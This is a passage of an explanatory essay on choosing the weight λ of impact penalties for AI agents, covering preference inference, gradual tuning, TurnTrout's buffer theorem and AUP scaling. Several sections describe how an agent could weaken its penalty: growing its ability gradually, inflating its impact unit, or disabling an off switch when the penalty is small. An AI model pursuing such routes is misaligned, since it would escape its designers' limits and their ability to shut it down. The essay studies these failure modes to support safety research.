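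A second way is to look at what people have already done. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. She probably cares about it, since few of the routes she could have taken would have spared it by accident. The algorithm simulates the pasts that each possible reward function for Alice would have produced, then selects the function under which the present state of the room is most probable.

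In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a toy train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, and the robot's task reward gives points only for standing at the door. An agent with a relative reachability penalty lets the train stop, because using up a battery counts as impact. Their algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, because one battery has already been used and the train is running. The robot therefore delivers the new battery. The learned reward separates a welcome side effect from an unwelcome one, which no choice of λ could do here.

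The exchange rate comes back when the robot has to combine what it learned with what Alice asked for. Shah and colleagues add the two rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

θ<sub>Alice</sub> holds the inferred weights, for instance on the number of broken vases, and θ<sub>spec</sub> holds the weights of the specified task. Here λ multiplies the task, so a larger value means a bolder robot. They tuned it for their own method as well as for the penalties they compared it with. Shah and colleagues note that the two rewards will often conflict, since the inferred one usually favours leaving things as they are and the task calls for some change.

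The numbers in θ<sub>Alice</sub> have their own units, because the algorithm assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between actions worth about the same to her and nearly always takes the best one when the difference is large. The size of an inferred weight therefore reflects how consistently she acts. If she minds broken vases a lot but is clumsy, the algorithm will infer only a weak preference.

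The weight also depends on what the designer assumes about the past. When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption that the robot knows where Alice started, the inferred penalty for broken vases became smaller, because in many of the possible pasts she never went near a vase. Assuming a longer past makes the penalty larger, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she was careful.

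In another room, Alice's route never passed near the vase. The robot knew where she had started, inferred that she did not care whether the vase broke, and broke it. It avoided the vase once it no longer knew her starting point, because in some of the histories it then considered, she would have passed near it. The method would also miss things that people value but did nothing to arrange, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. In all of these tests, the designer had listed in advance the features that might matter, such as broken vases and carpets.

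Every such method has to assume what people were choosing between. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes this assumption explicit by treating many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. If a person punishes a robot for what it did, the method assumes the person preferred the behaviour they expected, which the robot may never have seen. It treats the state of a room as a choice among all the states the room could have been in. Designers who put different options in the set will infer different preferences from the same evidence.

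Asking Alice avoids some of this guesswork. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could consult her when her inferred preferences conflict with her instructions. In the living room with the boxes, the robot might ask whether sparing the vase is worth two more steps, each of which loses 1 point. If she says yes, the vase is worth at least 2 points to her. The detour avoids 4 units of measured impact, so λ should be at least 0.5 for that choice. Her flatmate may say no, and someone must then decide whose answer sets λ.

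## Can a safe coefficient be found by lowering it gradually?

If Alice and her flatmate cannot agree about the vase, the designer may try to find λ by experiment. The designer starts with λ so high that the agent does nothing, since any impact would lose it more points than the task could earn, then lowers λ a little at a time until the agent begins to do useful work. Lindner and colleagues note that designers often tune λ this way. The designer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many points a vase is worth, and only has to recognise acceptable behaviour when the agent shows it.

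The procedure works in the living room example. Suppose the designer starts λ at 10 and lowers it by 1 at a time. The robot stays put from 10 down to 5. At 4, staying put and taking the detour tie, and at 3 the robot takes the detour. The designer stops there, well above 0.5, where the robot would start walking through the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure for much more powerful systems and thought it unsafe. The designer has little idea which values of λ are useful, and so can't tell how fast to lower it. In their example, the designer lowers λ a million times while the agent does nothing, and then the next step skips the useful range and makes the agent dangerous. They worried more that there may be no useful range.

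### A good plan that no coefficient selects

An example with three plans shows both problems. An agent runs a paperclip factory, and its task reward rises with output from 0 to 1. It can do nothing, which earns no reward and has no impact. It can run the factory normally, which earns 0.4 and has an impact of 5. Or it can seize the region's steel and electricity, which earns the full 1 because the designer's reward counts only paperclips. This catastrophe has an impact of 8 in case 1 and 50 in case 2. All the numbers are invented. The table gives each plan's score at four values of λ.

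| Plan | Task reward | Measured impact | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the factory normally | 0.4 | 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe, case 1 | 1 | 8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Catastrophe, case 2 | 1 | 50 | −9 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

In case 1, no λ makes the agent run the factory normally. Doing nothing beats normal running whenever λ is above 0.4/5 = 0.08, and the catastrophe beats normal running whenever λ is below 0.6/3 = 0.2. Every value of λ meets at least one of these conditions. As the designer lowers λ, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 1/8 = 0.125, then switches straight to the catastrophe. Lowering λ in smaller steps does not prevent this.

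The reason is easier to see on a graph with impact on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis. A straight line from doing nothing to the catastrophe has a height of 0.625 at an impact of 5, and normal running lies below it at 0.4. Lowering λ is like resting a ruler on the points from above and tilting it from steep to flat. The ruler pivots on doing nothing until it touches the catastrophe, and it never touches normal running. A gamble with a 5/8 chance of the catastrophe, and otherwise doing nothing, has the same average impact as normal running and a higher average reward, so an agent that maximizes the penalised reward would prefer the gamble.

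With these three plans, some λ selects normal running only if normal running earns more reward per unit of impact than the catastrophe does. The catastrophe earns 2.5 times as much reward, so its impact must be more than 2.5 times as large, which here means more than 12.5. Its impact is only 8, so no λ selects normal running, even though the measure correctly ranks the catastrophe as the worst of the three.

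TurnTrout proves that any plan the agent chooses at some λ is also a plan it would choose under some cap on total impact (a later section discusses caps). The converse is false. For example, a cap of 6 would make the agent in case 1 run the factory normally.

### How large the steps can be

Case 2 has a safe range for λ, between about 0.013 and 0.08. Normal running beats doing nothing below 0.08, as before, and the catastrophe now beats normal running only below 0.6/45, or about 0.013.

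Suppose the designer starts the coefficient at 1 and lowers it by 0.1 each time. At 0.1 the agent still does nothing. The next setting is 0, which removes the penalty, and the agent seizes the steel. Lindner and colleagues note that, in general, a search with a fixed step may always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

Now suppose the designer halves λ each time. The sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and at 0.0625 the agent runs the factory normally. The next two halvings, to about 0.031 and 0.016, are also safe. Halving works because the top of the safe range is six times the bottom, and halving cannot skip a range whose ends differ by more than a factor of two. It also avoids the million idle steps, since a designer who started at λ = 1,000,000 would reach the safe range after 24 halvings.

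Halving the coefficient can still miss a narrower range. If the catastrophe had an impact of 14, the safe range would run from about 0.067 to 0.08, and halving would go from 0.125, where the agent does nothing, to 0.0625, where it chooses the catastrophe. Dividing by 1.1 each time would find this range, but any fixed divisor would miss some narrower range.

The designer gets no warning while lowering λ. At λ = 0.2 the agent does nothing whether the catastrophe has an impact of 8, 14 or 50, so the designer cannot learn which case applies by watching it. One remedy is to search for λ where mistakes do little harm. Lindner and colleagues describe designers who test each choice, including the strength of the penalty, in a series of increasingly realistic environments. For example, a designer could run a trading system on past market data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. A λ that works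 in a simulator is safe in the real world only if the agent has similar plans available there, with similar rewards and impacts.

In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that a designer may misjudge whether the agent has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its plan that people do not. They also warn that the range may be unstable. For instance, the factory agent in case 2 could be running normally at λ = 0.05 and then discover a way to seize the steel with an impact of 8 instead of 50. The new plan scores 0.6 against 0.15 for normal running, so the agent would switch to it even though the designer had changed nothing.

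### A guaranteed gap before the catastrophe

TurnTrout gives a more hopeful account of the same search, in which R = 1/λ rises from a small value, so λ falls from a large one. At a high enough λ, the agent chooses the best of the plans with the least impact, and at a low enough λ it maximizes the task reward. In between, the agent moves from its current plan to whichever plan offers the most extra reward per extra unit of impact. Each plan is best over at most one unbroken range of λ, so the agent never returns to a plan it has left.

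In case 2, the rates measured from doing nothing are 0.08 for normal running and 0.02 for the catastrophe, so normal running appears first. The catastrophe's rate then falls to 0.013, just as the newspaper job's rate fell once you had taken the mowing job. A catastrophe with a very large impact therefore tends to appear late, even if its task reward is very high.

The designer cannot work out in advance the full order in which plans appear, because a realistic agent has far too many of them. Bounding the point at which one particular plan appears does not help much either. TurnTrout notes that if the computer stores rewards as 32-bit numbers, another plan may earn only 0.0000001 less than that plan. If the plan has an impact of 5, λ must fall to 0.00000002 before the bound guarantees that it will appear, and the catastrophe may have happened long before then.

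The way out is to stop asking for a particular plan. Let *I*<sub>c</sub> be the smallest impact that any catastrophe could have, and *I*<sub>r</sub> the largest impact of any reasonable plan. Let *g* be the gap in task reward between the best reasonable plan and the worst. Assume that task reward lies between 0 and 1 and that doing nothing has no impact. The argument then has two steps:

1. A catastrophe earns at most 1 point more than doing nothing and has an impact of at least *I*<sub>c</sub>. The agent therefore cannot choose it while λ is above 1/*I*<sub>c</sub>.
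2. The best reasonable plan earns more than *g* points above any plan that falls short of the reasonable ones, and its impact is at most *I*<sub>r</sub>. It therefore beats all those plans once λ is below *g*/*I*<sub>r</sub>.

Between these two values the agent chooses a plan that earns at least as much as the worst reasonable one and is not a catastrophe. The range exists if the second value is larger than the first, and its width, counted as a ratio, is

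$$\frac{g/I_r}{1/I_c} = g \times \frac{I_c}{I_r}$$

TurnTrout says there is a buffer of α if this ratio is at least 1 + α. In the post's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of the reasonable plans and the gap in reward is 0.3, so the ratio is 3 and the buffer is 2. After λ first becomes low enough to guarantee a reasonable plan, it must fall to a third of that value before any catastrophic plan can be optimal.

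For example, suppose that reasonable plans have impacts up to 5 and rewards from 0.4 to 0.7, and that catastrophes start at an impact of 50. The guaranteed range then runs from λ = 0.02 to 0.06. Halving λ from a higher value cannot skip this range, because its top is three times its bottom. A refined version of the theorem widens the range by comparing the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. The catastrophe adds at most 0.6 to the reward and at least 45 to the impact, so it cannot score higher than the reasonable plan when λ is above about 0.013. This raises the ratio of top to bottom from 3 to 4.5.

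In case 1 no safe range exists, and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. Even if the designer counts every plan with a positive reward as reasonable, so that the gap is almost 0.4, the ratio is at most 0.4 × 8/5 = 0.64, which is below 1.

### What the designer has to supply

The four numbers in the theorem are the two impacts and the rewards of the best and worst reasonable plans. A designer who knew them could set λ to *g*/*I*<sub>r</sub> on the first try instead of lowering it gradually, so the hard part is estimating these numbers.

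The ratio of the impacts matters most, and the designer needs a lower bound on it that holds for every catastrophe open to the agent, including those nobody has thought of. TurnTrout concedes that reasoning about this ratio will be informal, but considers it better than a vague sense that the penalty is probably severe enough. The designer can at least ignore how much the task reward overrates each catastrophe, because the theorem already assumes the worst case, a reward of 1.

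How large the ratio can be depends on the impact measure. Suppose the designer uses undiscounted relative reachability and scores each plan once, by the state it leads to. A task that requires breaking one vase has an impact of 0.5, and no plan can score above 1, however much the agent destroys. The ratio is therefore at most 2, so the theorem guarantees a safe range only if the reasonable plans differ in reward by more than half the scale.

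The designer also has to decide which plans count as catastrophes and which as reasonable. In the living room, suppose that a broken vase counts as a catastrophe and the detour is the only reasonable plan. Rewards there run from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 1, so step 1 gives 6/5 and step 2 gives 4/1, and the theorem guarantees the detour for λ between 1.2 and 4. The true range is wider, from 0.5 to 4. But a designer who does not mind a broken vase would count the straight route as reasonable too, and the theorem would then not guarantee that the vase survives. The designer therefore still has to judge how much the vase matters. Sorting plans into groups is a coarser judgement than setting an exchange rate, but it does not account for harms that fall short of a catastrophe.

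The theorem also depends on the task reward being bounded. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson objected that a plan with an impact of 10<sup>50</sup> and a utility of 10<sup>1000</sup> would win, and said he would prefer a hard limit on impact. TurnTrout replied that the reward is bounded. Under that bound, a plan with an impact of 10<sup>50</sup> beats doing nothing only if λ is below 10<sup>−50</sup>.

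Finally, the designer needs a safe value of λ to start from. The buffer is a ratio between two values of λ and doesn't show where either of them lies. TurnTrout sets an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1 and plans to begin at R = 1, which is also λ = 1. This could still go wrong, because nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. Suppose the designer of the factory agent in case 2 measures impact in units 100 times larger, so that normal running has an impact of 0.05 and the catastrophe 0.5. The safe range for λ is then between 1.3 and 8, and at λ = 1 the agent seizes the steel at once, although the buffer is unchanged.

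TurnTrout suggests measuring the impact of making one paperclip, setting R to that amount, and then raising R by the same amount at each step. The first three increases divide λ by 2, 1.5 and about 1.33, so each step is proportionally smaller than the last. If making one paperclip has an impact of 1 in the original units of case 2, the agent starts running the factory at the thirteenth setting, and the catastrophe cannot win until after the seventy-fifth. The next section considers whether paperclips are the right unit.

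### When every action changes a lot

TurnTrout's argument depends on a measure that gives catastrophes a much larger impact than ordinary work. Lindner and colleagues describe why this is hard to achieve in many real environments, which are chaotic. In a chaotic environment, a small disturbance can grow into a large difference, so a robot moving through a field can change the weather weeks later. Almost any action then has a large measured impact compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing. The agent stays idle unless λ is very small, a problem Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive. At a very small λ, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm.

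In the factory example, this can close the safe range. Suppose that in case 2 any action at all adds *B* units of impact, because of the weather and similar effects. Normal running now has an impact of 5 + *B* and the catastrophe 50 + *B*. The difference is still 45, so the agent still prefers the catastrophe to normal running when λ is below 0.013. But the agent starts work only when λ is below 0.4/(5 + *B*), which falls as *B* grows. When *B* reaches 25, the two thresholds are equal and there is no safe range. At *B* = 1,000, the catastrophe has only about 4 percent more impact than normal running.

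How much this matters depends on which actions set off the large changes. If moving around does, the agent cannot do ordinary work. Lindner and colleagues see less of a problem if only firing a weapon does, because a penalty that prevents firing rarely interferes with the task. The problem may also be smaller for a penalty that measures changes in the agent's abilities instead of physical changes, since a change in the weather usually doesn't affect a robot's ability to carry boxes.

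The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent with an excellent physics simulator counts the effect of its movements on the weather as impact, while a weaker agent cannot foresee that effect and so ignores it. Designers would not want to limit the agent's foresight, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects. They could instead have the agent describe the world in coarser terms, for example by forecasting total sales instead of modelling every customer. Lindner and colleagues point out that a chaotic change can still show up in coarse features, such as the weather in a given place. They add that an advanced system might do better by changing its own description of the world, which would take the choice away from the designer.

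Another remedy is to compare probabilities instead of two specific histories. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for a different candidate and decides the result. Compared with the single history in which the AI stayed off, the breakfast had an enormous impact. But nobody could have predicted which way it would push him, so each candidate was about as likely to win with the AI on as with it off, and comparing those probabilities shows hardly any impact. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 and knew of no impact penalty that used it.

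Probabilities help only with effects that the agent cannot predict. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human adds almost nothing to the total. To exclude planetary orbits from the measure, the designer must decide that people care less about them than about lives.

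Armstrong and Levinstein thought that some large effects might be unavoidable even for a very modest task. People would report and discuss the fact that the AI had done anything at all, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI. They therefore preferred to keep the penalty strict and exempt the effect the designer wants. For example, the measure could ignore the content of the one message the AI sends, while still penalizing everything else it does. This approach blocks other routes to influence but does not make the message itself safe.

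In a more elaborate version, the task is to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not save the planet, since that is a large change. The designers instead build two AIs and ask each for one coordinate. Each is designed to consider only the case where the other is switched off, where the laser would miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. Both give correct answers and the laser hits. The trick fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. The designers must also know exactly which effect they want, and choosing λ plays no part in obtaining it.

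### Tuning since then

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel conclude that using a penalty in this way is an open problem even if the impact measure is correct. They write that lowering λ until the agent is useful assumes that the agent changes smoothly from safe and ineffective to harmful and effective, and is both safe and effective at some point in between.

*TherapyGym* (2026) tested several values of λ in training a therapy chatbot, though its penalty was for unsafe replies and not for impact. The researchers rewarded the chatbot for the skills of cognitive behavioural therapy, subtracted λ times the safety penalty, and tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. At 0 the chatbot learned the skills, but its rate of safety violations was 0.43, compared with 0.13 at λ = 0.1. At 0.2 and 1 the total reward often turned negative early in training, which destabilized learning, so they chose 0.1.

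In this case, the usable range ended at less than twice the chosen value. How far it extended below is unknown, because the researchers tried nothing between 0 and 0.1. The high settings also failed for a reason that TurnTrout's theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is about an agent that always finds the best plan for a given λ, but a learning system has to explore to find good plans, and a heavy penalty can stop it from exploring. A designer who starts with a very high λ may therefore see an agent do nothing because it hasn't learned the task, rather than because the penalty at that λ outweighs the task's reward.

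*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, adjusts λ while the system runs instead of searching for one fixed value, and provides a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. The designer must choose that rate, which a later section discusses.

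## Does dividing the penalty by the agent's own ability to act remove the judgement?

A designer who lowers λ step by step needs a safe value to start from, but λ = 1 was safe for the factory agent when impact was measured in one unit and disastrous when it was measured in another. Turner and colleagues removed the dependence on units by dividing the penalty by a reference quantity they call SCALE. In their experiments, SCALE is the agent's total ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty is the change in those abilities as a unitless fraction of the total. If a 20 percent change meant the same thing for every agent and task, designers could find one good λ and use it everywhere.

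### The formula term by term

The full reward that an AUP agent maximizes is

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \times \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The fraction divides PENALTY by SCALE, which is the sum of the attainable utilities. This is the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals if it did nothing for one step and then pursued each goal separately. The auxiliary rewards have to be positive, since otherwise SCALE could be zero or negative.

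Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and is about to push a crate. If it does nothing, it could earn 60, 30 and 10 points on them. If it pushes the crate, it could earn 50, 36 and 10. The penalty is 10 + 6 + 0 = 16, because a gain counts as much as a loss. SCALE is 100, so the scaled penalty is 0.16, and at λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.11 points of task reward.

Without SCALE, the size of the penalty would depend on the point values the designer happened to choose for the auxiliary goals. A goal that gives 10 points for an intact vase calls for the same behaviour as one that gives 1 point, but its attainable utility is ten times as large. If the designer multiplied all three goals by 10, the penalty would rise from 16 to 160 and SCALE from 100 to 1,000, so the fraction would still be 0.16. The division also offsets the effects of the number of auxiliary goals and the discount factor.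 Going from 5 goals to 30 adds the same number of terms to the penalty and to SCALE. A higher discount factor gives more weight to the distant future, which makes attainable utilities larger. A goal that gives at most 1 point per step is worth at most 10 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 250 at 0.996.

The fraction does change if the designer rescales only some of the goals. Multiplying only the third goal by 10 leaves the penalty at 16, since pushing the crate doesn't affect that goal, but raises SCALE to 190. The scaled penalty falls by about half, to 0.084. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every auxiliary reward at random from the same range, 0 to 1.

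### Why the agent stops at λ above 1

Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes all the agent's attainable utility, so the net reward is 1 − λ and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. The division keeps this threshold the same in different gridworlds, even though Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary goals at random for every trial. The attainable utilities might add up to 900 in a small room and 6,000 in a larger one, but the penalty divided by SCALE is 1 in both (900/900 and 6,000/6,000).

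This gives a designer a safe place to start. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, any λ above 1 keeps the agent idle, and the designer can lower λ from there without guessing at units.

But the threshold is 1 only because the agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal. By choosing that reward, the designer has decided that at λ = 1 finishing the job exactly offsets the loss of every ability the agent has.

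The threshold also depends on the convention that finishing the job ends the episode. Suppose the robot instead delivers its box and then waits in the room, still able to do nearly everything it could do before. If the delivery reduces its total ability by 2 percent, the net reward for delivering is 1 − 0.02λ. Ignoring the penalties for ordinary movement, the agent then keeps working at any λ up to 50. The delivered box is the same whether or not the episode ends. The argument for a threshold of 1 already fails to apply to one published gridworld, in which a vase rides a belt, because that world has no goal square and the agent earns its point for lifting the vase off.

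In the world with the off switch, Turner and colleagues found that the version of the agent that looks only one step ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The agent can't both leave the switch alone and reach the goal in that world, and at λ above 1 the goal is not worth reaching. The higher λ therefore kept the agent from touching the switch by removing its reason to pursue the goal, rather than by making it weigh shutdown correctly.

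The one-step comparison greatly underestimates the effect of disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch when it could still do so a step later, the penalty is only 1, although being shut down would lose it 250 points. SCALE is then about 249, so at λ = 0.67 the agent loses less than 0.003 points for disabling the switch. Dividing by SCALE puts the penalty in sensible units, but it can't restore an effect that the comparison missed. Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating further ahead, as described for the delayed breaking of a vase.

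### Where zero lies

Turner and colleagues prove exactly which changes to the auxiliary goals leave the penalty alone. Suppose the designer replaces every auxiliary reward *X* with *cX* + *b*, where *c* is positive. This changes nothing about which behaviour is best for each goal. The extra *b* arrives at every step, and the discounted sum of those payments is *b*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. So each attainable utility changes to

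$$Q_i' = c\,Q_i + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

PENALTY is made of differences between two such values, so the constant cancels and PENALTY is multiplied by *c*. If SCALE is also a difference, such as the penalty of some mild reference action, it is multiplied by *c* as well, and the scaled penalty doesn't change. If SCALE is the agent's total ability, it still contains the constant, once for every auxiliary goal. In that case, multiplying by *c* still leaves the scaled penalty unchanged, but adding the constant changes it.

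Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards can have a large effect. At a discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 1/0.004 = 250 to each attainable utility. Suppose an agent could earn 125 points on an auxiliary goal after doing nothing and 100 after breaking a vase. The table shows how the addition changes the penalty for breaking the vase at λ = 0.67.

| Auxiliary reward | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking the vase | Change as a share of ability | Task reward lost |
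|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 125 | 100 | 20% | 0.134 |
| Plus 1 at every step | 375 | 350 | 6.7% | 0.045 |

The goal is in substance the same in both rows, since an agent pursuing it would act the same way and the broken vase would set it back by 25 points in each. Yet the penalty for breaking the vase has fallen by two thirds. Temperature scales have the same problem. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100 percent, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is an increase of 36 percent. Percentage changes are meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, and an auxiliary goal has none. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. Drawing them between 1 and 2 would have described the same goals equally well but made the penalty much weaker.

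Raising λ does not fully repair this. To restore the old penalty of 0.134 for the vase, the designer would have to triple λ to 2.01. But ending the episode still takes away all of the agent's ability, so the penalty for finishing the job would be 2.01 points, and an agent that earns 1 point for the goal would never finish. No single value of λ restores both penalties. (It would if the designer also credited the extra point for every step after the episode had ended. Finishing would then take away 125 out of 375, and tripling λ would bring everything back.)

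When SCALE is total ability, the designer no longer has to pick a common unit for the auxiliary goals, but still has to pick a zero point, perhaps without noticing. The designer also has to pick λ, which sets how many points of task reward a given fraction of ability is worth.

### The same loss for a more capable agent

The scaled penalty also depends on the agent's total attainable utility. Suppose breaking a vase reduces that total by 5 points. If the total is 100, the scaled penalty is 0.05, and at λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.0335 points of task reward. For an agent with a total of 1,000, the same 5-point reduction gives a scaled penalty of 0.005 and a loss of 0.00335 points of task reward. With the same vase and coefficient, the more capable agent needs only a tenth as much task reward to justify breaking it.

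The scaled penalty for the same damage depends on how an agent's losses grow with its ability. If an agent with ten times the ability also loses ten times as much, its scaled penalty is the same. For example, suppose an auxiliary goal rewards making widgets, and breaking a machine halves the output of any agent that uses it. An agent that makes 100 widgets loses 50, one that makes 1,000 loses 500, and the scaled penalty is 0.5 for both. More generally, the scaled penalty stays the same whenever extra ability multiplies the reward the agent could get with the damage and without it by the same number.

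Other losses stay fixed. If a goal gives a one-time bonus of 5 points for an intact vase, breaking the vase loses 5 points, however good the agent is at everything else. Some losses even shrink, since a capable agent may be able to repair or replace the vase. The scaled penalty then falls faster than the agent's ability rises. The vase's owners might instead want more care from a more capable agent.

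In the published gridworlds the effect is limited, because each of the 30 auxiliary goals is worth at most 250 points, so SCALE can't exceed 7,500. A bounded scale has a different problem, which Turner raised in later work on very capable agents. He thought the gap in power between an agent that achieves 50 percent of the possible reward and one that achieves 90 percent is far smaller than the gap between 90 and 99 percent. An agent might get to 90 percent by being useful to its designers and taking basic precautions, but the last few points probably require taking power away from people. Dividing by total ability ranks these gains the other way round. With a maximum of 250, going from 125 to 225 is a gain of 80 percent and going from 225 to 247.5 is a gain of only 10 percent, so at λ = 0.67 the penalties are 0.54 and 0.07.

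### An agent that can change its yardstick

SCALE is recalculated in every state, so the agent's own actions affect it. An action that raises the agent's total ability lowers the penalty for every later side effect, as long as the later losses don't grow in proportion. However, the formula penalizes the gain itself. The penalty for losing ability in one step is at most λ, because the agent can't lose more than it has, but the penalty for gaining ability has no such limit. If an agent goes from 100 to 1,000 in a single step, its scaled penalty is 900/100 = 9, or about 6 points at λ = 0.67.

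The same growth incurs a much smaller penalty if the agent spreads it out. If the agent increases its ability by 1 percent at each step, the scaled penalty is 0.01 each time, because the divisor grows along with the ability. It takes 232 steps to reach ten times the original ability, and the penalties add up to about 2.3, or 1.55 points of task reward. (In the limit of very small steps, the total is λ times the natural logarithm of the growth.) Growing slowly reduces the penalty for becoming ten times as capable by almost three quarters. Afterwards, each side effect that lowers attainable utility by 5 points reduces the agent's reward by 0.00335 points instead of 0.0335.

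The lower penalties on side effects would not by themselves make up for the growth until the agent had caused about 51 side effects. But an agent usually has a better reason to gain ability, because it can then get more task reward. A designer who tests λ early, when the agent has an ability of 100, would then find that it gives a tenth as much protection against fixed losses later.

### Counting in paperclips

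Dividing by the effect of a mild action, instead of by total ability, avoids the problem with zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure* works this out in detail. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. At every step the agent estimates what the penalty would be if it sent the signal, and this estimate is the *impact unit*. The agent then maximizes

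$$\text{task reward} - \sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{N \times \text{ImpactUnit}}$$

Here *N* is a whole number that the designer chooses, and the task reward lies between 0 and 1. An action with a penalty larger than *N* impact units loses more than 1 point, so the agent never takes it. In the notation used so far, impact is measured in paperclips and λ = 1/*N*.

Suppose breaking the vase lowers the value of the earlier auxiliary goal, which was worth 125 points, by 25, and making a paperclip lowers it by 0.5. The table compares the two ways of scaling the penalty.

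| Change to the auxiliary goal or the agent | Vase as a share of total ability | Vase in paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50 |
| Every reward multiplied by 10 | 20% | 50 |
| 1 added to every reward | 6.7% | 50 |
| Agent ten times as able, both losses unchanged | 2% | 50 |

The count in paperclips stays at 50 in every row, as the invariance proof by Turner and colleagues predicts for the middle two. The last row shows that the paperclip is also a steadier unit when the agent becomes more capable. According to the post, an agent with a solar system's worth of computing power would have about the same allowance of impact as before, because it keeps re-estimating the unit. It might make many times more paperclips by using that allowance more efficiently.

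Someone still has to choose the reference action whose impact sets the unit, and that means deciding what counts as mild. In one of the post's examples, an agent earns 1 point if a square is painted, and it can paint the square by knocking over a bucket. One of its four equally weighted auxiliary goals is to have the square unpainted. Knocking over the bucket makes that goal impossible and doesn't affect the other three, so the penalty is 0.25. With *N* = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5 and the agent's score is 0.5, so it paints the square. If the reference action had an impact of only 0.2, the scaled penalty would be 1.25 and the score −0.25, so the agent would do nothing.

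*N* matters just as much. In another example, an agent expects a person to switch it off, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95. With the same unit of 0.5 and *N* = 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which is more than the 1 point the agent can earn at most, so it accepts shutdown. At *N* = 2, the scaled penalty would be 0.95, which is less than 1 point, and the proof that the agent accepts shutdown would no longer apply.

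The post lists the lack of hard-coded trade-offs as a strength of the method, but *N* is such a trade-off, since it sets how much impact a full point of task reward can justify. Turner acknowledges in the same post that he sees no way to find the lowest useful and safe level of impact automatically without bringing in values, and he leaves open whether a general level could be "good enough". Measuring impact in paperclips doesn't make the choice easier for a person either, because few people have a view on how many paperclips' worth of impact is acceptable for an afternoon of cleaning. A reference action closer to the job, such as moving one box, would at least give the designer something to compare with.

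The agent can influence this impact unit too. If it could make the paperclip device more disruptive, the unit would grow and every other action would look smaller. The post describes several ways to block this. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the task's maximum reward. The designer can also replace the paperclip device with 50 similar actions, use the smallest nonzero impact among them, and then keep the smallest value calculated so far. The aim is to keep the unit no larger than the impact of making a paperclip.

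These safeguards all err towards caution, and can go too far. Suppose the unit is usually 0.5, but the agent once underestimates it at 0.005. The smaller value stays in force, so every later action is penalised a hundred times as heavily. An allowance that covered the vase twice over would now cover only a fiftieth of it. If the unit falls to zero, the agent gives a penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing. An agent that could undo anything would lose no ability by making a paperclip, so its unit would be zero and it would stay idle forever.

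A reader of the post also objected that people might be used to the paperclip device but slightly more inclined to switch the agent off after anything unfamiliar. Being switched off affects every goal, so each unfamiliar action would count as much as making many paperclips, and the agent could do little except make paperclips. According to the post, some of this is an advantage, because it would discourage actions that people might disapprove of.

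### The agent's own goal as the yardstick

Turner later proposed dropping the auxiliary goals for very capable agents. If the penalty is based on the agent's ability to achieve an unrelated goal, such as staying switched on, the agent might become much better at its task without measurably changing that ability. Turner's example is a machine that watches the agent and restricts it to its old level of ability whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal. The agent could then gain any amount of power without penalty. This trick doesn't work if the auxiliary goal is the task itself, because the penalty would then apply to any improvement at the task.

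The simplest version divides the change in attainable task reward by the task reward the agent could attain after doing nothing. Turner pointed out that this denominator grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty. He replaced it with the disadvantage of inaction, and his final penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

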